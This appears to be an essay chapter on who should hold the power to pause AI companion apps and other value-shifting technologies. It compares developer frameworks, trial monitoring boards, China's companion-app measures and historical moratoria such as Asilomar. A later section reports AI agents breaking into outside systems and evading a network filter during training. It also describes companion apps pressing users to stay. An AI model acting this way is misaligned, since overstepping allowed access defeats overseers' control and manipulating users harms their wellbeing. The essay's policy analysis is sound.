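When everyone is exposed to a technology, it may also change their views about which methods are acceptable. Someone who grew up with a companion app that begged her not to log off may see the begging as ordinary affection. If officials had listed begging as a forbidden method before launch, an auditor could still notice that the app was doing it, even if it no longer seemed wrong to her.

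## Who should hold the trigger?

An auditor who finds a companion app sending messages that beg users to stay can only report it, so someone else needs the authority to pause the app. Whoever holds this trigger must be able to get the data and understand it, and should have nothing to gain from pausing the app or leaving it running. They must also act before the product spreads much further, and give people who dislike the decision some reason to accept it. Developers, independent boards, states and international bodies could each hold the trigger, but none meets all four requirements.

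### Developers

Developers know the most about their technology and can act fastest. The companion app's operator has every conversation on its servers and can withdraw a feature overnight, but it loses money if it does. Scientists have sometimes decided whether to pause their own work, as at the 1975 Asilomar conference on gene splicing, but a company also answers to investors.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that lists which capabilities call for extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, the company reviews whether its safeguards are good enough. The definition contains no number, and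 DeepMind itself chooses the situations, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. Because the threshold is about misuse, a companion app whose ordinary conversations slowly made people care less about their friends would probably never reach it.

OpenAI once had something closer to a tripwire. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each model's persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical. If a model was still rated high after safeguards, OpenAI could not release it, and if it was still rated critical, OpenAI could not continue developing it. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracked. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

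Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other criteria, the harm would be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow change in what people value would almost never qualify. This is a defensible policy for catastrophes, and Karnofsky also doubts that advance commitments suit harms that build up gradually. But OpenAI, the company that would have had to pause, was free to remove the rule without the agreement of anyone outside it. Under the framework, an internal group advises, OpenAI's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the decision.

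### Boards that see what the sponsor cannot

Medicine has long had a way to keep a company from judging its own results. Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group, usually of doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Some also include an ethicist or a patient representative. Members must have no serious financial stake in the result and take no part in running the trial.

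During the trial, only the committee and the statistician who prepares the results see them broken down by treatment group. The sponsor and the trial's doctors see at most the pooled figures. If they knew the drug was doing worse, they might treat patients differently or change the trial in its favor. The committee compares the results with the stopping boundaries and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor usually makes the final decision. In 2002, for example, the board monitoring an American trial of combined hormone therapy in older women recommended stopping it because the increase in breast cancer had crossed the boundary for harm. The US National Institutes of Health, which sponsored the trial, stopped it.

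Drug sponsors have good reasons to follow a committee's advice to stop. A company that kept giving patients a drug after its own committee had called for a halt would face questions from ethics committees, regulators and eventually courts. An app operator that ignored a similar committee would face much less pressure, unless a law required it to publish the recommendation.

Blinding the operator would also be harder. Even if only a committee could see how the companion app's users compare with the waiting list, the operator would still have its own usage records. It could guess much of the result from these and change the app before the next survey.

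Trial committees disband when the trial ends, while a tripwire may last as long as the product. Members who serve for ten years, on fees the operator pays, may come to share the operator's views even if none of them owns shares in it. Fixed terms and payment from a common fund would help. Choosing the experts is a harder problem, because no profession is trained to recognise a bad change in values the way heart specialists are trained to recognise a heart attack. A committee's decisions would be easier to defend if it judged only whether the indicator had crossed the threshold.

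### China's measures

States can order a company to stop. China's measures on human-like AI services are the most detailed example so far of how a state might use that power over companion apps. Much of the coverage describes the December 2025 draft, which differs from the final text in ways that matter here. Singer and Sheehan (2026) explain in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm.

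The final version, translated in full by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), drops the human takeover. When a user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final version also drops the instruction to assess every user's dependence. The provider must still show a pop-up or similar reminder to any user in whom it finds signs of excessive dependence, but a provider that doesn't check carefully will find few such users.

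Users also see a separate time reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary ties this reminder to signs of dependence, but the rules themselves apply it to all users. Providers must also let people leave as soon as they ask, without prolonging the conversation, so an app that pressed users to stay would break the rules regardless of survey results.

A provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service, adds companion features, reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, when new technology changes the service significantly, or when there are possible risks to national security or the public interest. The provider does the assessment itself and sends it to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the reports on paper once a year and can inspect the company on site. The report must cover the number of users, their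 ages, how long they spend on the service and how the provider handles emergencies and complaints, but it does not have to cover the share of users who are dependent or any measure of what users value. So although the state has the authority to halt a service, it sees mainly what the company chooses to measure.

Several parties can suspend a service:

| Who acts | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
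| **Provider** | It discovers a major safety risk | Must respond, for instance by restricting functions or suspending the service |
| **App store** | An app breaks the rules | Refuse to list it, add a warning, suspend it or remove it |
| **Cyberspace, industry and police authorities, among others** | The provider breaks the measures and no other law sets a penalty | Order corrections, and require a halt to new registrations or other services |
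| **The same authorities** | The provider refuses to correct the breach, or the case is serious | Order the service to stop, and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

The fine can reach 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if people's lives or health have been harmed. That would matter little to a large company, so the order to stop is the stronger deterrent. Officials who find a fairly large risk but no breach of the rules can summon the company's head, and the company must then make the changes they require. This lets officials act early, but an outsider would find it hard to tell why they had acted.

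### The features that disappeared first

The largest companies acted before the measures took effect. In early July, ByteDance announced that customised agents on Doubao, its chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users, would go offline on July 15, according to Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*. These agents had let users turn the chatbot into a tutor, a role-playing character or a companion with a fixed personality. The notice mentioned only "product function adjustments". Alibaba gave Qwen users less than a week's notice before it disabled human-like and user-created agents on July 10, and users also lost access to their old conversations. Tencent had done the same with Yuanbao in June, as The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports.

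Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) describes many complaints from people who had lost virtual companions. According to its headline, Beijing deleted them, but China's rules for services with "sustained emotional interaction" don't forbid virtual partners for adults. ByteDance and Alibaba may have removed the companions to keep their main chatbots outside those rules. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, which fits that guess.

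Unclear rules would make such caution more likely. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the final measures for leaving key concepts and the position of the regulated companies unclear. They propose assessing risks in advance and setting separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

Some of the users the measures were most meant to protect kept using AI companions. Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*, a state media report, quotes a ninth-grade student who could still give AI agents different personalities. In adult mode, which has no time limit, she could easily send more than 1,000 messages in one session. A 16-year-old who had talked about his problems with Doubao's companions stopped when they disappeared, although nobody had measured whether he was dependent on them.

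These withdrawals show that developers can act quickly when a state threatens them, and that a state can cause a pause without taking responsibility for it. No official had to announce that a threshold had been crossed, so users had no finding to dispute and no stated condition for ending the pause.

### Capture

A regulator is captured when it starts serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. This can happen through bribery, but more often it happens because officials depend on the industry for information or their superiors want the industry to grow.

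Under China's measures, the state must both supervise human-like services and encourage innovation in them. Two of the five bodies that issued the measures, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry, are responsible for economic development. The draft would have required companies to get a user's separate consent before training their models on that user's conversations. Singer and Sheehan called this a major blow to the companies and a prime candidate for softening. The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. That may be a sensible compromise, since general chatbots improve by learning from conversations, but it is also what one would expect if regulators were listening closely to the industry.

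Independent boards can be captured too, particularly if few experts understand the technology and most of them hope to work for its makers. Moving the trigger from a company to a board therefore helps only as long as the board has its own funding and its own access to the data.

### A values trigger in the hands of a government

A captured state is too slow to order a pause. A state can also order one too readily, because a government can use a rule against changing people's values to preserve the values it prefers.

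Suppose an AI tutor encourages its pupils to question authority, and they come to value self-direction more and conformity less. An indicator based on Schwartz's questionnaire would register a large, fast shift. A government that disliked the result could order a pause and truthfully say it was following a neutral rule, without ever mentioning dissent.

Article 8 of the Chinese measures forbids providers to flatter users into emotional dependence that damages their real relationships. A separate clause forbids content that violates "socialist core values", spreads "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own) or promotes illegal religious activity. The same authorities, including the police, enforce both clauses and can suspend a service for breaching either. They could therefore suspend a companion for talking too freely about politics, as well as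 for making its users dependent.

The Chinese state already has procedures for deciding which influences on people's minds it will accept. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to uphold socialist core values, and a standards committee later specified how to test a model's outputs for illegal content. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes a further rule, from March 2026, under which outside experts must review algorithms able to guide "social consciousness".

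Complying with the dependence rule may also require surveillance, because a provider can hardly notice that a user is becoming dependent without analysing private conversations. El Comercio's *Por qué China considera una amenaza la IA que imita las relaciones* describes a young man who posted a farewell message on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in early 2024. The company's suicide-prevention team sent his posts to five police stations, and officers found him in a park before he could kill himself. Few people would object to that rescue, but a provider could use the same channel to send the police a user's political opinions.

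Motives are hard to establish from outside. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) relays a report that links the measures to the country's shrinking population. The text of the measures refers to dependence and health but does not mention births. Both motives could be real, and a user who has lost her virtual boyfriend cannot tell which one mattered.

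An authoritarian government that faces no effective courts will suppress dissent with or without a tripwire. A tripwire is more dangerous where courts do protect speech, because it could supply a lawful reason to halt a product that a minister could not simply ban. The safest rule would ignore the content of people's values. It could cover dependence, deception and hidden instructions to push users in one direction, with a right of appeal and an automatic end date. Like any rule that tests only how values change, it would allow an honest product that made people crueller.

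### International bodies and citizens' assemblies

An international body would be harder for a single government to misuse. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It asks states to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and insist on explicit consent and transparency. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It calls for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction, with clear information for consumers.

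UNESCO's recommendation is not binding. Governments have to put it before their own authorities and report on what they have done, but UNESCO cannot punish a government that does nothing, inspect an implant company, or order a pause. Even this non-binding text took two years to produce after the decision to draft it. An international body could still help by providing common definitions, since a company would gain less by moving to another country if it faced the same test for dependence everywhere.

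A citizens' assembly has a different kind of legitimacy, because organisers choose members of the public at random, within quotas for things like age and region, and give them time to hear experts and argue. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and voters approved a change to the constitution in 2018. That is far too slow for an alarm about an app, but an assembly could set the threshold beforehand or decide whether a long pause should continue. Its members could include people who had never used the product.

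| Holder | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Best access to data | Poor, since a pause costs it money | Days | Weak outside the company |
| **Independent board** | Good if it gets the data | Good if the developer neither picks nor pays it | Weeks | Rests on expertise |
| **State** | Often depends on the developer's reports | Free of the developer's profits, but open to capture and political motives | Weeks to years | Strong if voters and courts can correct it |
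| **International body** | Little of its own | Hard for one state or company to control | Years | Broad but distant |

### One body measures, another decides

Splitting the work between different holders can combine their strengths. Trial committees do this by separating the recommendation from the decision. England's hospital alert system does too, though its regulator often gave no visible reason for pursuing or dropping a case.

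In 2025, the China Youth and Children Research Center, which does not run a chatbot, surveyed more than 8,500 minors in China. More than 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI and did not want to talk to real people (Xinhua, 2026). But the measures do not oblige a regulator to act on such a figure.

Whoever defines the measure also holds part of the trigger. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on China's cybersecurity standards committee, for deciding when a chatbot is having an "emotional interaction". A conversation would qualify if it met any two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it shows a structured empathetic style. A small change to the third criterion could bring millions of conversations under the rules or take them out, without the regulator deciding anything.

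Two bodies can also share the decision itself. Suppose each body, judging independently, would vote to pause 80 percent of harmful products and 10 percent of harmless ones. If both must agree, they will pause 64 percent of the harmful products and 1 percent of the harmless ones. If either can act alone, the figures are 96 percent and 19 percent. As with repeated tests, the differences would be smaller in practice, because both bodies would look at much the same data.

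Requiring both the measuring body and the regulator to agree to a pause is a good defence against political misuse, because a government would have to control both. But it also makes a pause easier for a company to block, because the company has to capture only one of them.

The two dangers need different defaults. For the companion app, a public institute with its own budget could draw the sample and publish the result to everyone at the same time. The regulator could order a pause only after the institute had reported a crossing, so a minister could not start one on his own. After a report, enrolment would stop at the review deadline unless the regulator refused and published reasons that a court could examine. A company that had captured the regulator would then need it to defend the refusal in public. If the company had captured the institute instead, it could keep a crossing from being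 reported, so a second team should have the right to see the raw data and repeat the survey.

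## Have self-imposed pauses held?

When nobody can order a pause, the people doing the work have to stop voluntarily and trust their rivals to do the same. Biologists did this in 1974, and people who propose a pause today still cite them. The biologists were worried about germs rather than changes to human values, and they had no products on sale yet, so their example shows how a voluntary pause fares under favourable conditions.

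### The experiments that biologists gave up

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* step, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Fredrickson later directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research.

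In June 1973, Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. Other laboratories were already asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes between bacteria. Berg's decision to give up his own tumour-virus experiment had not stopped some of them from planning the same kind, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

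Berg and ten colleagues published their recommendations on July 26, 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
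- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

The scientists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" plans to put animal DNA into bacteria. Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) reports that they kept the list of paused experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

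This was a moratorium rather than a tripwire because it had no measured indicator, and so no threshold. The committee admitted it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It could call for a pause with the Academy's backing, but it had no power to stop anyone. The pause was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again.

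### Seven months without a known breach

Some scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grace reaches the same conclusion. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the evidence is the absence of any known breach. That is still fairly good evidence, because scientists in the field relied on one another for materials and gained nothing from a discovery until they published it. Roy Curtiss, then at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop Type 1 experiments he had already begun.

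These scientists did not always keep their promises. A few years earlier, Andrew Lewis of the NIH had been reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. The NIH adopted his idea of a signed agreement, but Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers broke it. Scientists can hide carelessness in their own laboratories much more easily than an experiment they hope to publish.

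About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from February 24 to 27, 1975. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Scientists had learned little about the hazards in that time. The main new idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but most of these did not exist yet.

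On the last morning of the Asilomar conference, a large majority voted to end the pause and let work proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended matching containment to the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice (lab coats, no eating) to sealed laboratories with airlocks and showers. Some experiments had to wait for the weakened bacteria. Others remained off limits, including work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

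The biologists ended the general pause before they had clearly met the condition for lifting it, but they kept the riskiest work on hold until they could contain it. A tripwire could similarly allow the safest uses of a product to resume first.

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting, and full guidelines followed in 1976. The guidelines included something close to a measured threshold. For certain experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. This was a condition for starting work rather than a trigger for stopping it. Grace reports that the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than scientists had believed.

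The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, and by 2015 those rules placed few constraints on research. The feared epidemics never came. This doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because it caused a delay of only seven months and guarded against a danger that nobody could then estimate.

### What the scientists left out

The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, excluding the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique in weapons. Berg chose the participants, most of whom wanted to get on with their own experiments. Pollack later admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if they had affected his own work.

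Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, handed out an open letter at the meeting. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), complained that the meeting focused "on the means, not the ends".

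Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because they restricted it to scientific questions. Participants who disagreed about the future of genetic engineering could still agree on containment measures such as airlocks. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) also defend the scientists, and credit them with an openness to other disciplines, the media and the public that nobody has matched since.

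In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, to discuss topics from biological weapons to the rights of Indigenous peoples. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that they could not agree on a position for each theme. Instead, they published 27 appeals, each of which needed support from only a tenth of the participants. This fits the claim that a narrow agenda makes agreement easier, though nobody had asked the 2025 meeting to decide whether a pause should end.

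Cobb also says the narrow agenda hid a move by Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco to patent a key technique. The universities had acted secretly, and Berg was horrified when he found out a few weeks before the 1975 meeting. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that such self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but ultimately breeds distrust.

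The defence is convincing for germs, but much less so for technologies that change values. Berg and Baltimore themselves thought the Asilomar format unsuited to disputes that are not mainly scientific, such as the one over stem cells. The question of whether people should care less about their friends is not mainly scientific either. Parson, a legal scholar who studies climate engineering, distinguishes moratoria that manage a risk from those that arise from a conflict of principle. Research can end the first kind by showing that the risk is small, but it can't settle a conflict of principle. The makers of companion apps could still follow Asilomar's example on narrower matters, for instance by agreeing not to let a companion beg users to stay.

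### Bird flu, edited babies and mirror life

In late 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that he had made an airborne strain of H5N1 bird flu. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes how a US advisory board recommended removing key details from his paper and from a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka. In January 2012, both men and other researchers agreed to halt experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They promised to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year while governments reviewed their rules. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* uses the case to cast doubt on the excuse that abstaining is pointless because somebody else will do the work anyway.

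From October 2014 to December 2017, the American government imposed the next pause by withholding funding from experiments likely to make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* compares this to Asilomar but notes that the decision was top-down. The pause lasted far longer than the scientists' own, but few laboratories can do expensive work after their main funder has withdrawn. The argument over this research continued after the pause ended. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* contends that governing the research was never a technical problem for specialists to solve among themselves, and that virologists have since been sidelined.

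Voluntary restraint failed for heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that children pass the change on. In 2015, scientists including some leaders of the 1974 pause called on colleagues not to use it to make babies. *Trust in Science* notes that they presented the recombinant DNA debate as a direct precedent. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos.

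Some scientists abroad knew of He's plans and did not alert the authorities. Greely (2019) thinks they should have, but says people hesitate because nobody likes a "snitch" and because scientists trust one another to keep unpublished work confidential, which lets them discuss it freely. The habits that helped biologists share information in 1974 also helped He keep his experiment quiet.

A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019. Nobody else has publicly claimed to have done what he did, but this is weaker evidence of compliance than the absence of reported violations was in 1974, because a scientist who broke the earlier pause would have wanted to publish, while one who edited an embryo today would have good reason to hide it.

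In March 2019, several prominent researchers and ethicists called for a temporary global moratorium on creating gene-edited children. Laboratory research could have continued, Getz and Dellaire (2019) explain in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*. In their essay for The Hastings Center, they criticise a World Health Organization committee for avoiding the word "moratorium" and the committee's co-director for calling the idea vague. In 2025, scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Cobb notes that most countries already forbid creating gene-edited children by law, so today's restraint is only partly voluntary.

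The newest proposal is a moratorium on "mirror life". The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror organisms would use the opposite forms, and might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. NPR's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, belongs to a group that has called for the moratorium. Nobody can build a mirror organism yet, so compliance so far shows little about whether a pause would hold. But Cobb sees this as the right moment for a debate, because restricting a technology becomes much harder once large financial interests are involved.

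### AI companies that stopped training

The AI companies that paused some of their training between July and September 2026 had products to sell, but they paused in response to security incidents, not to changes in anyone's values.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

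On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

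These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop work it expects to profit from. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and outsiders could not easily check whether it had done what it announced. A break-in is also a definite event that other people can discover and complain about. If a companion app slowly made its users care less about their friends, there would be no such event to force a decision.

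| Pause | What set it off | Who could stop the work | What would end it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974–75** | Scientists' judgment of possible hazards | The scientists themselves | Better knowledge or containment, with a meeting within months | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| **H5N1, 2012–13** | Two experiments and public alarm | The researchers themselves | 60 days | Yes, for about a year |
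| **US virus funding, 2014–17** | Concern about risky experiments | The government, as funder | A new policy for reviewing the work | Yes, for work it funded |
| **Heritable editing, 2015–18** | Scientists' judgment of a new technique | Individual scientists and national authorities | Proof of safety and broad agreement, with no date | No |
| **Mirror life, since 2024** | Scientists' judgment of a future organism | Scientists and funders | Strong evidence of safety | Too early to say |
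| **AI training, 2026** | Security incidents | Each company | The company's confidence in its safeguards | Apparently, but hard to check |

None of the pauses in the table began because a measured indicator crossed a threshold. They are therefore evidence about whether people keep to a pause once it has begun, but not about whether crossing a threshold can lead people to start one.

### Conditions that went with compliance

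The pauses that held involved few actors. Suppose each laboratory has a 99 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. With 10 laboratories, the chance that all comply is about 90 percent. With 150, roughly the number of consumer neurotechnology companies worldwide, it is about 22 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real laboratories influence one another. But one defector can be enough to break a pause, as He Jiankui showed. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told NPR that a tiny number of people did this kind of work in 1975, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread.

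Pauses also held better when others could see the work. In 1974 scientists had to ask one another for plasmids, and funders knew what they were paying for. Most of the people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment felt bound to keep quiet.

People give up less in a short pause, especially if everyone stops together and nobody falls behind. But the H5N1 researchers paused for six times as long as they had promised, so a short term may matter most for getting people to agree to a pause.

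The remaining condition is a clear exit. *Germline genome editing* explains that a moratorium needs either a fixed term or a defined event that ends it, and that an open-ended one is a contradiction in terms. Without a clear exit, people may reasonably fear that they will never be allowed to resume. An article in Just Security about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight warns that moratoria are hard to undo and that people tend to remember them as stricter than they were. For example, many people describe a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity as a moratorium on climate engineering, although it was a non-binding invitation that allowed small-scale research.

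Six well-known cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, especially since several were present together in 1974 and several were missing in 2018. Other motives also helped. A lawyer at Asilomar frightened the scientists with a talk on liability, and many of them feared that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. Control over funding mattered too, although the biologists complied in 1974 before the NIH had any rules to enforce by withholding grants.

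### Products that earn money

Companies sometimes restrain themselves. Grace reports that biotechnology firms followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities, although they didn't have to. But the guidelines required them to pay for safer laboratories, not to give up sales. The Association of British Insurers went further with a voluntary moratorium on using the results of genetic tests. Making Science Public's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019) cites it as an example of a pledge that members could revoke at any time. Because the pledge covered competing insurers, none lost customers to a rival by keeping it. It also probably cost them little while few people took such tests.

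A pause would be much harder on the operator of a companion app. If 5 percent of its users leave every month and it stops enrolling new ones, it will have about 70 percent of its users left after seven months, the length of the recombinant DNA pause. After three years, which researchers might need to detect a lasting change in values, it will have about 16 percent. Meanwhile, its competitors would sign up the people it turned away.

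The other conditions are only partly met. A few companies run the largest chatbots, but many more can build a companion app on someone else's model. Anyone can check whether an app has stopped enrolling by trying to open an account, but only the operator knows whether it has made the companion less clingy. A clear exit is the easiest condition to meet, because a rule can state one. But if ending the pause depends on lasting values, the pause may take longer than the company can survive without new users.

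Consumer implants are a better candidate for a voluntary pause for now. Few companies could make them, surgery is hard to hide, and hardly anyone earns money from healthy users yet. Their makers would be giving up future sales rather than present income, much as the biologists of 1974 did. The proposed moratorium on implants lacks only the short duration and the clear conditions for ending. It is probably too late to rely on promises alone for companion apps. A joint pledge might hold if all the main operators signed it and a regulator was ready to impose the same pause on any that withdrew.
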